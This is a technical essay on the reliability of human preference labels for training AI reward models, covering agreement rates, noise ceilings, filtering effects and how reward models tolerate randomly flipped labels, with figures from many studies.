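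A reward model's high score can also be evidence that the raters' labels are accurate. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on arena prompts for which a human had picked a clear winner. The better model matched the human choice on 71.5% to 74.2% of pairs in three domains and on 87.5% of the 120 pairs in mathematics. If each choice came from one person and the reward model did not share that person's errors, at least 87.5% of the mathematics labels must have been right, give or take three points of sampling error. By the conversion above, two such voters would agree on at least 83% of pairs. An 80% ceiling from another task would have made this score look impossible, so a benchmark that covers several domains needs a separate ceiling for each.

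### The 2020 summarisation reward model

Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on summaries of news articles. The larger version, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, while labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. They wrote that the reward model "nearly matches" the labellers.

That description is fair, but the comparison does not show that the reward model was close to the best possible score. Labeller agreement of 66.9% implies an R of 0.51, so a perfect reward model would have scored about 75%. The actual model's correlation with true quality was about 0.70, compared with 0.71 for a single labeller. These estimates are rough because the agreement rate had a standard error of 4.3 points.

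An appendix has three more comparisons, all on summaries of Reddit posts. In the first, the reward model agreed with labellers 70.8% of the time, and labellers agreed with each other 68.6% of the time. The corresponding figures were 62.3% and 60.4% in the second comparison, and 69.7% and 70.8% in the third. These differences are all small enough to be chance, and they suggest that the reward model agrees with a labeller about as often as another labeller does.

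The appendix also reports agreement with the combined verdict of at least three labellers. In all four settings, the reward model agreed with the group more often than with individuals, as expected if its errors and theirs are at least partly independent. On the news summaries, its agreement was 66.5% with individuals and 80.0% with the group. That increase is larger than the table above would suggest, but the group figure has a standard error of 6.1 percentage points.

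### Noise ceilings for ratings on a scale

When people rate outputs on a scale, researchers usually test a model by its correlation with the average rating. The highest correlation the model can reach is the square root of that average's reliability. In the running example, this limit is 0.80 with one rater and 0.94 with four.

*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives this ceiling for datasets where some items have more ratings, or more disagreement, than others. A perfect predictor gives each item's expected rating. The square of its correlation with the observed averages is the variance of the expected ratings divided by the variance of the observed averages. To estimate the variance of the expected ratings, Cumlin calculates the noise in each item's average from the spread of its ratings, averages this noise over the items, and subtracts it from the observed variance. The squared ceiling should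 equal the correlation between two independent rounds of rating, so Cumlin tested the method by splitting the raters of four datasets in half. For one set of speech recordings, the method predicted a correlation of 0.798 between the halves, and the observed correlation was 0.801. The prediction was furthest off for another speech dataset, with 0.258 predicted and 0.297 observed.

Cumlin then used the ceiling to interpret a model that predicts speech quality. The model's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.873 on all recordings to 0.621 on clean ones, while the ceiling fell from 0.954 to 0.816. Part of the drop in the model's correlation therefore came from the ratings, probably because clean recordings sound very similar.

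The ceiling rises considerably with the number of ratings per item. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked in photographs. Single ratings had a reliability of only 0.138, and the ceiling was 0.366 for one rating per image, 0.780 for ten and 0.870 for twenty. *SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) averaged eight ratings of how strongly a property applies to a word. Individual raters agreed only weakly, but averaging gave ceilings of 0.85 to 0.92. The model reached 75% to 81% of the ceiling.

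Randomness in training can further lower the ceiling on a model's correlation with human ratings. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained each of their image-rating models ten times with different random seeds and measured how well the versions agreed. They calculated the highest correlation to expect from a single version as the square root of the human ratings' reliability multiplied by the model's reliability.

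The highest score a perfect model could reach is easy to confuse with the score of a typical person. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports both for tests of spoken fluency in a second language. The average of 80 raters was so reliable that a perfect model could reach a correlation of 0.99 with it, while one trained rater reached about 0.62. The paper also reports a figure of 0.83, but warns that this is its scorer's result after correction for noise, not a human score. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) also reports both measures, and estimates the typical person's performance by correlating each rater with the average of all the others.

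### The leave-one-out ceiling in TASTE

*TASTE* applies the leave-one-out idea to preference labels. It defines its first ceiling, the 74.1% already mentioned, as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four. But its formula divides the number of votes for the winning design by five, which includes the designer's own vote in the majority. Five designers who tossed coins would average 0.69 on this formula, although each would match the majority of the other four only half the time.

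If we leave out the designer's own vote and count a 2–2 tie among the others as half a match, the reported splits give a single-rater ceiling of 0.60. *TASTE* reports an accuracy of 0.611 for its own small reward model, trained on the dataset, and describes this as approaching a single-rater ceiling of 0.741. By the corrected figure, the model had already reached the level of one designer. The best ready-made model scored 0.543.

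The 0.741 figure is closer to what a perfect model could achieve. With an agreement rate of 57.6%, R is about 0.24, and under the normal model a perfect reward model would score 76% against the majority of five. *TASTE* gives a second ceiling of 0.767, which assumes that a model gets every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right and half of the 3–2 pairs. The two estimates are close, which supports the paper's 78% threshold.

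*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) divides each item's annotators into two groups to avoid counting the same votes twice. One group's labels set the ceiling, and the other's test the model. If a model beats the ceiling by more than the margin of error, the paper treats this as a warning that the ceiling is too low, test labels have leaked, or the two calculations do not match. It does not treat this as evidence of superhuman performance.

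Each of these ceilings applies to only one group of raters. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) examined 1,600 summaries rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. Each group's average ratings were reliable, so both groups had high ceilings. One language model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the language model's scores did, and a model 64 times larger did not close the gap.

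## How reliable human preference labels are

Most published agreement rates for pairs of AI outputs lie between 55% and 80%. Under the normal model, these rates correspond to an R of about 0.16 to 0.81. Much of this variation comes from how researchers measured agreement, including which ratings they excluded before calculating it.

### Two early datasets

To collect comparisons of Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and fired the lowest performers. On pairs of summaries from a single model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are two and four points respectively, so the difference could easily be chance.

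Agreement between researchers reached about 95% on pairs they had discussed, but we can't convert that figure into R because their errors are no longer independent after discussion. Discussion raises the agreement rate whether it corrects a mistake, such as a misread post, or leads everyone to make the same mistake.

Anthropic gave its raters more freedom by letting them decide what "helpful" meant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to chat with a language model and pick the more helpful of two replies at each turn. They selected workers mainly for the quality of their own messages. When the researchers labelled about 320 of the test comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, a rate they described as poor compared with similar projects.

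The lower figure may reflect a difference between the Anthropic workers' and the researchers' ideas of helpfulness, and not necessarily more carelessness by the workers. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the 320 comparisons were a poor sample, because their reward model scored several points lower on them than on the full test set. On the other hand, agreement would probably have been even lower if the dataset had not left out every comparison for which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest available preference.

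Agreement between two groups also doesn't determine the reliability of either one. If both groups track the same true quality with independent errors, the correlation between them is √(R₁ × R₂). Agreement of 63% corresponds to a correlation of 0.40, which could mean a reliability of 0.40 for both groups, or 0.64 for the researchers and 0.25 for the crowdworkers.

### Agreement rates in 2025 and 2026

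Recent projects often hire experts and give them much longer for each comparison, but agreement has not risen much. For *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, people from the relevant occupation compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them, taking over an hour per comparison on average. They agreed 71% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's summary labellers had five years earlier.

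In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three experts from a pool of 16 judge each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, and all three agreed on 57.8%.

They also give the result as Fleiss' kappa, one of several coefficients that correct for the agreement we would expect by chance:

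κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two options that raters choose about equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.428. Under the normal model, the same agreement rate gives an R of 0.62, so readers who took kappa for the reliability of the underlying judgements would think the experts much noisier than they were. The running example, with R = 0.64, would have a kappa of 0.44. By topic, kappa ranged from 0.348 for the arts (R of about 0.52) to 0.503 for law and regulation (R of about 0.71).

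Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels, and conclude that their model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. But they tested the model against the majority verdict of three experts. With an R of 0.62, a perfect model would match that verdict about 85% of the time, so their model has much more room to improve than they suggest.

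Agreement also depends on how subjective the comparison is. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build better training data for reward models, people relabelled pairs that already had human labels. They matched the original label on 81% of pairs with uncontroversial preferences and on 76% of pairs where people might reasonably differ.

### Ties and missing labels

Studies are harder to compare when raters can declare a tie. In *TaP* (2025), annotators chose between two responses or called them equal, and agreement on 300 pairs was nearly 80%. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues asked five experts to rank research reports three at a time, also with ties allowed. Two experts gave the same verdict on only 55.0% of pairs. For comparison, they list three other benchmarks of research reports with agreement rates between 68% and 84%.

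The 55.0% agreement is low partly because the paper counted it as a full disagreement when one rater chose an output and the other called a tie. The paper states that giving these cases half credit would raise agreement to 82.9%. That figure cannot be right, because half credit for all of the remaining 45% would bring the total to only 77.5%. Still, the rule for ties can change the result by more than most of the differences between studies.

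In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators judged 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a preference for one answer. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, was 0.47 with ties included. When both annotators being compared preferred one answer, kappa averaged 0.68. The higher figure is not a better estimate of reliability for the whole set, because excluding ties also excludes many of the closest pairs.

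Measured reliability depends partly on the choice of coefficient. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters judged each of 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues, and their ratings gave a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59.

For many datasets, nobody can calculate rater agreement. *Whose Gold?* (2026) describes a search for preference data that kept each annotator's labels, which found little. It gives the example of PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations, in which no two people rated the same item. Where agreement figures exist, they may come from a small set of shared items. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison, but drew about 10–20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool.

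### How filtering raises the coefficient

When people rate outputs on a scale, researchers often measure agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In the usual version, the penalty is the square of the difference, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one:

weighted κ = 1 − (mean squared difference between two ratings of the same output) / (mean squared difference between ratings paired at random)

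In the running example, two ratings of the same answer differ only because of their errors, and their mean squared difference is 2 × 0.36 = 0.72. For ratings paired at random, it is 2 × 1 = 2. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.72/2 = 0.64, the same as R. The two are equal whenever both raters' scores have the same mean and spread. So unlike kappa for two-way choices, weighted kappa can estimate R directly if nobody has filtered the ratings first.

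*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used weighted kappa to monitor about 1,000 annotators, who rated chatbot answers for Nvidia from 0 to 4 on five qualities.

| Quality | Initial ratings | After improvements | After final filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
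| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

The rise from 0.465 to 0.706 for helpfulness has several causes. Nvidia and its contractor clarified the guidelines, for instance on how to judge answers to unclear requests, which could make any annotator more reliable. They also removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. When the first three helpfulness ratings of an answer were more than two points apart, they collected two more and kept the three that agreed most. Wang and colleagues don't report how much each change contributed.

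The rise from 0.706 to 0.791 came entirely from discarding disagreements. In the final step, the team dropped about 10% of the samples because their remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points, and nobody rated anything again. Across all stages, the project excluded about half of its annotations.

This kind of filtering can make random labels look perfectly reliable. Suppose three people choose between two answers by tossing a coin. If they disagree, two more people toss coins, and we keep the three votes that agree most. Any five votes for two options include at least three that are the same, so the votes we keep are always unanimous. Kappa is therefore 1, although R is 0. On a five-point scale, filtering still raises kappa, but by less, because five random ratings need not include three equal ones.

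With real raters, filtered labels are better than single ones, but by less than the coefficient implies. If five raters with R = 0.64 label each pair and we keep three matching votes, the kept votes always agree with each other. They are right 88% of the time, compared with 80% for a single label, and a sixth rater would agree with them only 77% of the time. A coefficient calculated after dropping the dissenters therefore doesn't measure how a new rater would judge the same outputs. To measure that, researchers would have to set some raters aside before filtering and compare their labels with the filtered ones.

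A higher reliability coefficient does not necessarily mean better training data. When Stiennon and colleagues left out labellers who agreed less with the researchers, their reward model did not improve.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons, which annotators rated on a six-point scale from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better". The team again kept the three most similar ratings out of as many as five, and dropped comparisons where even those three differed widely. They credit the high figure to strict recruitment and quality control, as well as this filtering. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science and work experience for programming. But kappa was 0.894 for science and 0.897 for programming, almost the same as the 0.896 for general questions, where the requirements were lower. Filtering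 alone could have raised all three figures to a similar level, though expertise may still have helped if science and programming are harder to judge.

The unfiltered figures are far lower. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed HelpSteer2 with every annotation included. It turned the ratings into preferences by subtracting one answer's helpfulness score from the other's, and found a weighted kappa of 0.389. The weighted kappa for MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, was 0.268. If we read these values as R, two people forced to choose a side would agree on about 63% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 59% in MultiPref.

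Filtering explains only part of the gap between 0.389 and the 0.791 in the table. Some requests are easy for every chatbot and others are hard for all of them, which helps raters agree on scores for individual answers. Subtracting the scores of two answers to the same request removes the effect of difficulty and leaves only the difference between the answers, which is what matters for best-of-n selection.

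Filtering doesn't mislead readers when a paper discloses it and gives the unfiltered result. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* started with six annotators and dropped one because that person's agreement with the others was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among the remaining five. Since the paper gives both numbers, readers can see that the change was small.

### Whether people repeat their own choices

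Two raters may disagree because of random error or because they consistently want different things. Asking each rater to repeat the same comparison helps to tell these apart, since a rater with consistent preferences should make the same choice twice.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their own preference judgments. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, only one of which drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 (68%). They repeated 34 of the 46 choices they had marked "much better" (74%) and 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (59%).

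The researchers screened 100 candidate pairs per participant and kept the 15 in which personal information made the most difference, so the two responses in a pair were not near-copies. The 32% of preferences that were not repeated include switches to "about the same", so complete reversals were less common. With only 75 comparisons, the standard error is at least five percentage points, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

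If people typically repeated 68% of their choices, the correlation between one person's repeated judgements would be about 0.54 under the normal model. A single choice would then match that person's own long-run preference about 76% of the time, so even a reward model built for a single user would have to learn from noisy labels. The researchers tested their reward model only on the "much better" comparisons. It predicted 72.8% of them correctly, which is about as often as participants had repeated such choices.

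People's standards can also drift over months of labelling. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers compare a model's summaries with human-written ones in most batches. Labellers preferred the model's summaries at a roughly constant rate. This makes a large shift in the group's standards unlikely, but individual labellers' standards could still have shifted in opposite directions.

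### Why similar outputs get less reliable labels

R falls when the candidates in the pool are more alike, even if the raters are just as careful, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. In the running example, halving the standard deviation of true quality would lower R from 0.64 to 0.31 and the agreement rate from 72% to 60%. The table shows the effect for several spreads of true quality, with the error variance fixed at 0.36. The last column gives the share of correct picks when a single rater selects the top sixteenth of a large pool.

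| Standard deviation of true quality | R | Agreement rate | Label accuracy | Correct picks, top sixteenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.80 | 80% | 85% | 64% |
| 0.8 (running example) | 0.64 | 72% | 80% | 52% |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 60% | 69% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 53% | 60% | 17% |

Wrong picks also cost less when the candidates are alike, because the best answer is only slightly better than the others.

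After filtering, HelpSteer2's annotators agreed much less about coherence than about helpfulness, with a weighted kappa of 0.428 compared with 0.791. They were apparently just as precise about coherence but had smaller differences to detect. Modern chatbots nearly always write coherently, and the average coherence score was 3.6 out of 4, with a standard deviation of 0.65 compared with 1.27 for helpfulness. If these scores are averages of three ratings, and kappa is close to R, then the error variance of a single rating is about 0.39 for both qualities, while the variance of true quality is 1.48 for helpfulness and only 0.29 for coherence.

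Hwang and colleagues tested directly whether restriction of range lowers agreement by recalculating it for subsets of the six report-writing systems they had compared. Experts agreed on 73.1% of comparisons between a top system and the worst one, but on only 55.3% between the two best. This evidence is only suggestive, because if the 600 comparisons were spread evenly over all pairings of systems, each figure comes from about 40 comparisons and has a standard error of seven or eight points. Restriction of range also can't explain why agreement over all six systems was as low as between the two best.

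Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, estimated the reliability of a single grant reviewer from the same NIH proposals and 72 American Institute of Biological Sciences proposals that Bartoš and Martinková later analysed. Both sets covered the full range of quality, and the estimates were 0.34 and 0.37. When they kept only the proposals with the best average ratings, both estimates fell to zero once the subset was smaller than about 70% of the total. This may explain why Pier and colleagues found no agreement among reviewers of 25 proposals in 2018, a result that others cited as evidence that peer review is arbitrary. All 25 proposals had won funding, so they were probably similar in quality.

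This drop is steeper than restriction of range alone would produce. Erosheva and colleagues selected the top proposals using the same noisy ratings they then tested for reliability, so some proposals were selected because rating errors raised their scores. Under the normal model, keeping the 70% of proposals with the highest true quality would lower a reliability of 0.34 to about 0.20, while keeping the 70% with the highest average ratings from three reviewers would lower the estimate to about 0.08. Erosheva and colleagues also point out that with only two or three reviewers per proposal, standard methods can estimate reliability as exactly zero when it is actually higher.

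Best-of-n selection restricts the range of quality in a different way, because all the candidates come from one model answering one prompt. Stiennon and colleagues' hardest comparisons were of this kind, and researchers agreed with each other on 65% of them, which corresponds to an R of 0.45. To measure how reliably people can choose among sixteen such answers, a developer would need at least two people to rate the same sixteen. Agreement on a dataset that mixes strong and weak models would probably overstate that reliability.

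Human preference labels may become less reliable as models improve. Bai and colleagues expected the very best answers to become harder to identify as answers improve, and they found that their reward model was less accurate on pairs in which it gave both answers high scores. They give three possible reasons: two very good answers tend to be close in quality (restriction of range), telling sophisticated answers apart may take more skill, and the training data contained few excellent answers to learn from. The last reason would affect the reward model but not human raters.

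Experts can agree on most pairs even when the two outputs are similar in quality. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best research reports for each question so that their model would learn fine distinctions, and their experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs. Long reports may differ enough in content for experts to have a clear preference even when both are good.

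## Whether a trained reward model inherits its raters' random errors

In the running example, each rater's scores correlate with true quality at 0.80. A reward model trained on those raters' labels can exceed 0.80, because purely random errors do not change which answer in a pair most raters prefer. If 83% of raters would prefer the better of two answers, a single rater gets the pair wrong 17% of the time, but a reward model that has learned to predict the 83% preference rate always ranks the pair correctly. Reaching that accuracy requires many labels and rater errors that are purely random.

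### Why wrong labels leave the order intact

Suppose a share P of people would prefer answer A if nobody made mistakes, and each label then flips with probability p. (This p is the flip rate, not the selected share.) The share of labels that favour A is

(1 − p) × P + p × (1 − P)

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the reward model that best fits the labels predicts exactly this share. If P is 90% and the flip rate is 25%, the model predicts 70%. It is less confident than it should be, but it still scores A higher.

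*ROPO* (2024) derives the same relationship for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. A flip rate of p multiplies the distance between the predicted probability and one half by 1 − 2p, which in the example reduces it from 40 percentage points to 20. A probability that starts above one half therefore stays above it for any flip rate below 50%. At 50% the labels contain no information, and above 50% the model learns the reverse order.

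Wang, Liu and colleagues tested whether a reward model inherits random label errors by simulating thousands of labels for a single pair of answers with an agreed best answer. When 20% of the labels were flipped, training with the standard loss gave the best answer a predicted probability of about 80%. With 40% flipped, the probability was about 60%. They also propose a corrected loss that restores the original confidence.

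The flip rate can vary between pairs, as long as it is below one half for each of them. Under the normal model, it is always below one half, even for close pairs.

### How training pools labels across pairs

A developer with one label per pair can't take a majority vote. Sun and colleagues point out that estimating a separate score for each of N outputs takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, far more than the N/2 in a typical preference dataset. Statisticians in the 1970s avoided this requirement by modelling each competitor's score as a weighted sum of measurable features, so that every comparison helps to estimate the same weights. Sun and colleagues extend this method to neural networks and prove that the error in the predicted preferences shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate, provided that quality depends smoothly on the features.

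A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose quality is a weighted sum of d independent features with unknown weights. For each label, we subtract the rejected answer's features from the preferred answer's, and we average these differences over all n labels. A feature that improves answers will tend to be higher in the preferred ones, so its average settles above zero. Wrong labels pull the average towards zero but don't change its sign. For irrelevant features, the differences cancel out. If we use the averages as weights, the correlation ρ between the resulting score and true quality is approximately

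ρ² = (2R/π) / (2R/π + d/n)

This closely resembles the Spearman–Brown formula, with the number of labels per feature in place of the number of raters. With R = 0.64 and 1,000 features, the score matches a single rater (ρ = 0.80) after about 4,400 labels and the average of four raters (ρ = 0.94) after about 17,500. After 100,000 labels, ρ reaches 0.99. These numbers are only illustrative, because real reward models also have to learn which features matter, but the formula does not cap ρ at the single rater's 0.80.

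### The cost of wrong labels

Random errors make each label less informative. If each label has probability p of being wrong, and we count a correct label as +1 and a wrong one as −1, errors reduce the average label from 1 to 1 − 2p. The chance variation in an average of n labels is proportional to 1/√n, so keeping the same ratio of signal to chance variation takes 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many labels.

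| Flip rate | Labels needed, relative to perfect labels | Perfect labels that 100,000 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 64,000 |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 36,000 |
| 25% | 4 times | 25,000 |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 16,000 |
| 40% | 25 times | 4,000 |
| 45% | 100 times | 1,000 |

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same factor for a version of DPO whose loss corrects for flipped labels. Their proof covers a simple class of language models and assumes that the flip rate is known and constant. It gives a sufficient number of labels for a chosen level of performance, so another method might need fewer. They show that the same correction also works for the loss used to train reward models.

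Random errors require fewer extra labels to offset when they fall mostly on close pairs. In the running example, 20.5% of labels are wrong on average. If every pair had that flip rate, training would need 2.9 times as many labels as with perfect raters. Under the normal model, where errors fall mostly on close pairs, the averaging method above needs only 1/R, or 1.6, times as many. Mistakes on close pairs do less harm because those pairs reveal little about the weights.

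### When a model learns the errors as well

Pooling removes errors only if they are unrelated to the features of the answers. If raters tend to err in favour of long answers, pooling keeps that bias and the model learns to prefer length. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares the two cases for DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. With 40% of labels flipped at random, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 57.0%. When the flips depended on length, flipping only 10% lowered it to 51.7%, close to chance. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also tested flips that depended on the pair of answers, and found that the accuracy of standard methods dropped sharply as flips increased.

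A reward model can also memorise its training labels, including the mistakes. The standard loss encourages this in a large network, because a wrong label on a clear pair produces a large loss, and training adjusts the model most to reduce large losses. If the network has enough parameters and sees the same labels many times, it can fit each one separately instead of pooling information across them. Stopping training early helps, and Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models for only one pass through the data.

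Another remedy is label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the preferred answer a little below 100%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained a reward model on only the clearest tenth of Anthropic's pairs. The training loss soon fell to nearly zero while the loss on other pairs rose. They attribute this to the model learning surface patterns. Label smoothing prevented the problem and greatly improved the model.

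In practice, adding more labels does not always improve a reward model much. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* project added 12 million uncurated pairs to a small initial set, and its reward model barely improved. Even if 40% of those labels had been wrong at random, they would have been as useful as 480,000 perfect ones. Either many of the errors were not random, or the pairs taught the model little of what its tests measured.

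### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers can test how well reward models tolerate random errors by deliberately flipping some training labels. These flips add to the errors already in the data, but the same reduction factor applies. Flipping 30% of the labels at random reduces a dataset's effective size to 16% of what it was, however noisy the labels were to begin with.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained reward models from four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but random guessing would also keep a large share. If the best accuracy was 70%, keeping 95% of it would mean a score of 66.5%, and keeping 79% would mean a score of about 55%, five points above chance. The 79% was an outlier, though, and a chat-tuned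 version of the same base model kept 93% on the same dataset.

The accuracy losses are roughly what we would expect from cutting the dataset to 16% of its size, which undoes about 2.6 doublings. On the SafeRLHF dataset, Shen and colleagues found that each doubling raised accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7%, depending on the base model. Losing 2.6 doublings should therefore lower accuracy by about 6% to 12%, and the observed losses were 6% to 15%. The models' confidence also moved towards one half, as the theory predicts. On another dataset, this made the predicted probabilities more accurate because the models had been overconfident.

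Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models from two base models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on 160,800 of Anthropic's preference pairs. Wu varied the share of labels that were flipped and repeated each training run with different random seeds. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. Its accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% of labels flipped and fell to chance with 50% flipped.

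The average score difference between chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved at a flip rate of 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. In theory, small score differences should halve at 25% and large ones sooner. As flips increased, the smaller model made fewer confident predictions but no more confident mistakes, so it had become unsure rather than learned a reversed preference.

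Wu presents the stable accuracy as a warning that the usual test can miss corrupted labels, which is a fair concern because the flips did change the model. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model reversed its preference on 11% of the test pairs, but the reversals corrected almost as many errors as they introduced. The correlation between score and length also rose, from 0.16 without flips to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. A simple feature like length is easy to learn from few labels, so the model may still learn it when noise hides subtler features.

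One of Wu's results is hard to explain. Reversing every label in the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. In the averaging calculation above, the pairs with the largest differences matter most, so reversing them should do far more damage.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replaced labels with random ones instead of flipping them. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 8,677 comparisons from HelpSteer2, labelled on a seven-point scale, and tested it on two separate benchmarks. A random replacement favours each answer equally often, so replacing half of the labels weakens the signal about as much as flipping a quarter of them.

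| Labels replaced | Equivalent flip rate | Labels' worth in originals | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8,677 | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 4,900 | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 2,200 | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 540 | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 53.2% | 45.2% |

With three quarters of its labels replaced, the model still scored far better than chance on RewardBench. Small differences between rows may be luck. In a related test, the researchers moved every label one step up or down the scale, and the model's score on reasoning questions rose from 80% to 88%. Bad labels are unlikely to have caused that improvement.

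### Noisy test labels

Errors in the test labels make the drop in accuracy look smaller than it is. Wu left the test labels unchanged, but some were probably already wrong. Researchers at Anthropic had agreed with the original crowdworkers on only 63% of comparisons, which suggests that 25% to 28% of the labels are wrong. If a random quarter of the test labels are wrong, any change in a model's true accuracy appears half as large in its score. The 0.9-point drop at a 10% flip rate would then be a true drop of about 1.8 points.

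Ray Chowdhury and colleagues avoided this problem by using a task with a known answer. They used an existing sentiment classifier to decide which of two film reviews was more positive, then flipped 40% of the resulting training labels. They trained a reward model on about 10,000 pairs and used it to train a language model to write positive reviews. On the classifier's scale from 0 to 1, the reviews averaged 0.99 with clean labels and 0.78 with flipped ones. Correcting the loss for the flip rate raised the average to 0.94. By the cost factor, 10,000 labels with 40% flipped are worth only 400 clean ones, yet the reward model still learned much of the task from them.

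### Whether to remove or correct doubtful labels

Removing the least reliable labels raises the average accuracy of the remaining labels but leaves fewer of them. In the averaging method, adding a few less reliable labels helps as long as their value of 1 − 2p, where p is the flip rate, is more than half that of the others. For example, if most labels have a flip rate of 20%, adding a few with a flip rate below 35% still improves the model.

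This fits the results of the 2020 summarisation project. Labellers recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale, and Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out the less confident labels. Those labels were less useful than confident ones, but removing them made the reward model less accurate. Leaving out the labellers with lower agreement didn't help either.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the same project's data to train reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons each. One set had the highest agreement between labellers, one had the lowest, one had a spread of agreement levels, and one was chosen at random. The model trained on the spread was the most accurate on 1,267 other comparisons, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement set was clearly the worst. Labellers had split evenly on some of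 the low-agreement pairs, so the labels for those pairs were close to coin tosses. Unanimous labels are reliable, but Gooding and Mansoor argue that the differences between the outputs in those pairs are often too obvious to teach a model much. With such small training sets, the order of the top three could easily change in another experiment.

Correcting labels keeps all the data, and a reward model can help find the wrong labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic data in different random orders and averaged their scores. For about 25% of the training pairs, the average score was higher for the answer that the human had rejected, even though all ten models had trained on that human's label. The researchers then used GPT-4 to label pairs from a separate validation set. Its labels matched the human labels on only 16% of the 500 pairs where the reward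 models' scores most strongly contradicted the human label, and on 96% of the 500 where the scores most strongly supported it.

When the researchers trained new reward models on only the most doubtful pairs, accuracy was worse than chance. It improved considerably after they flipped those labels. This is fairly direct evidence that a reward model need not reproduce the mistakes in its training labels. It isn't conclusive, because GPT-4 and the reward models may share preferences that most people don't have.

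*RLTHF* (2025) reports a similar result. It flipped the labels that its model disagreed with, which were 25% of Anthropic's data and 20% of the Reddit summary data. Language models trained with DPO on the resulting data improved more than those trained on the original data, which suggests that the flips corrected more mistakes than they introduced. The two percentages are also close to the error rates that rater agreement implies, about 25% to 28% for Anthropic's labels and 17% to 20% for the summaries, but this doesn't prove that the model found the right labels to flip.

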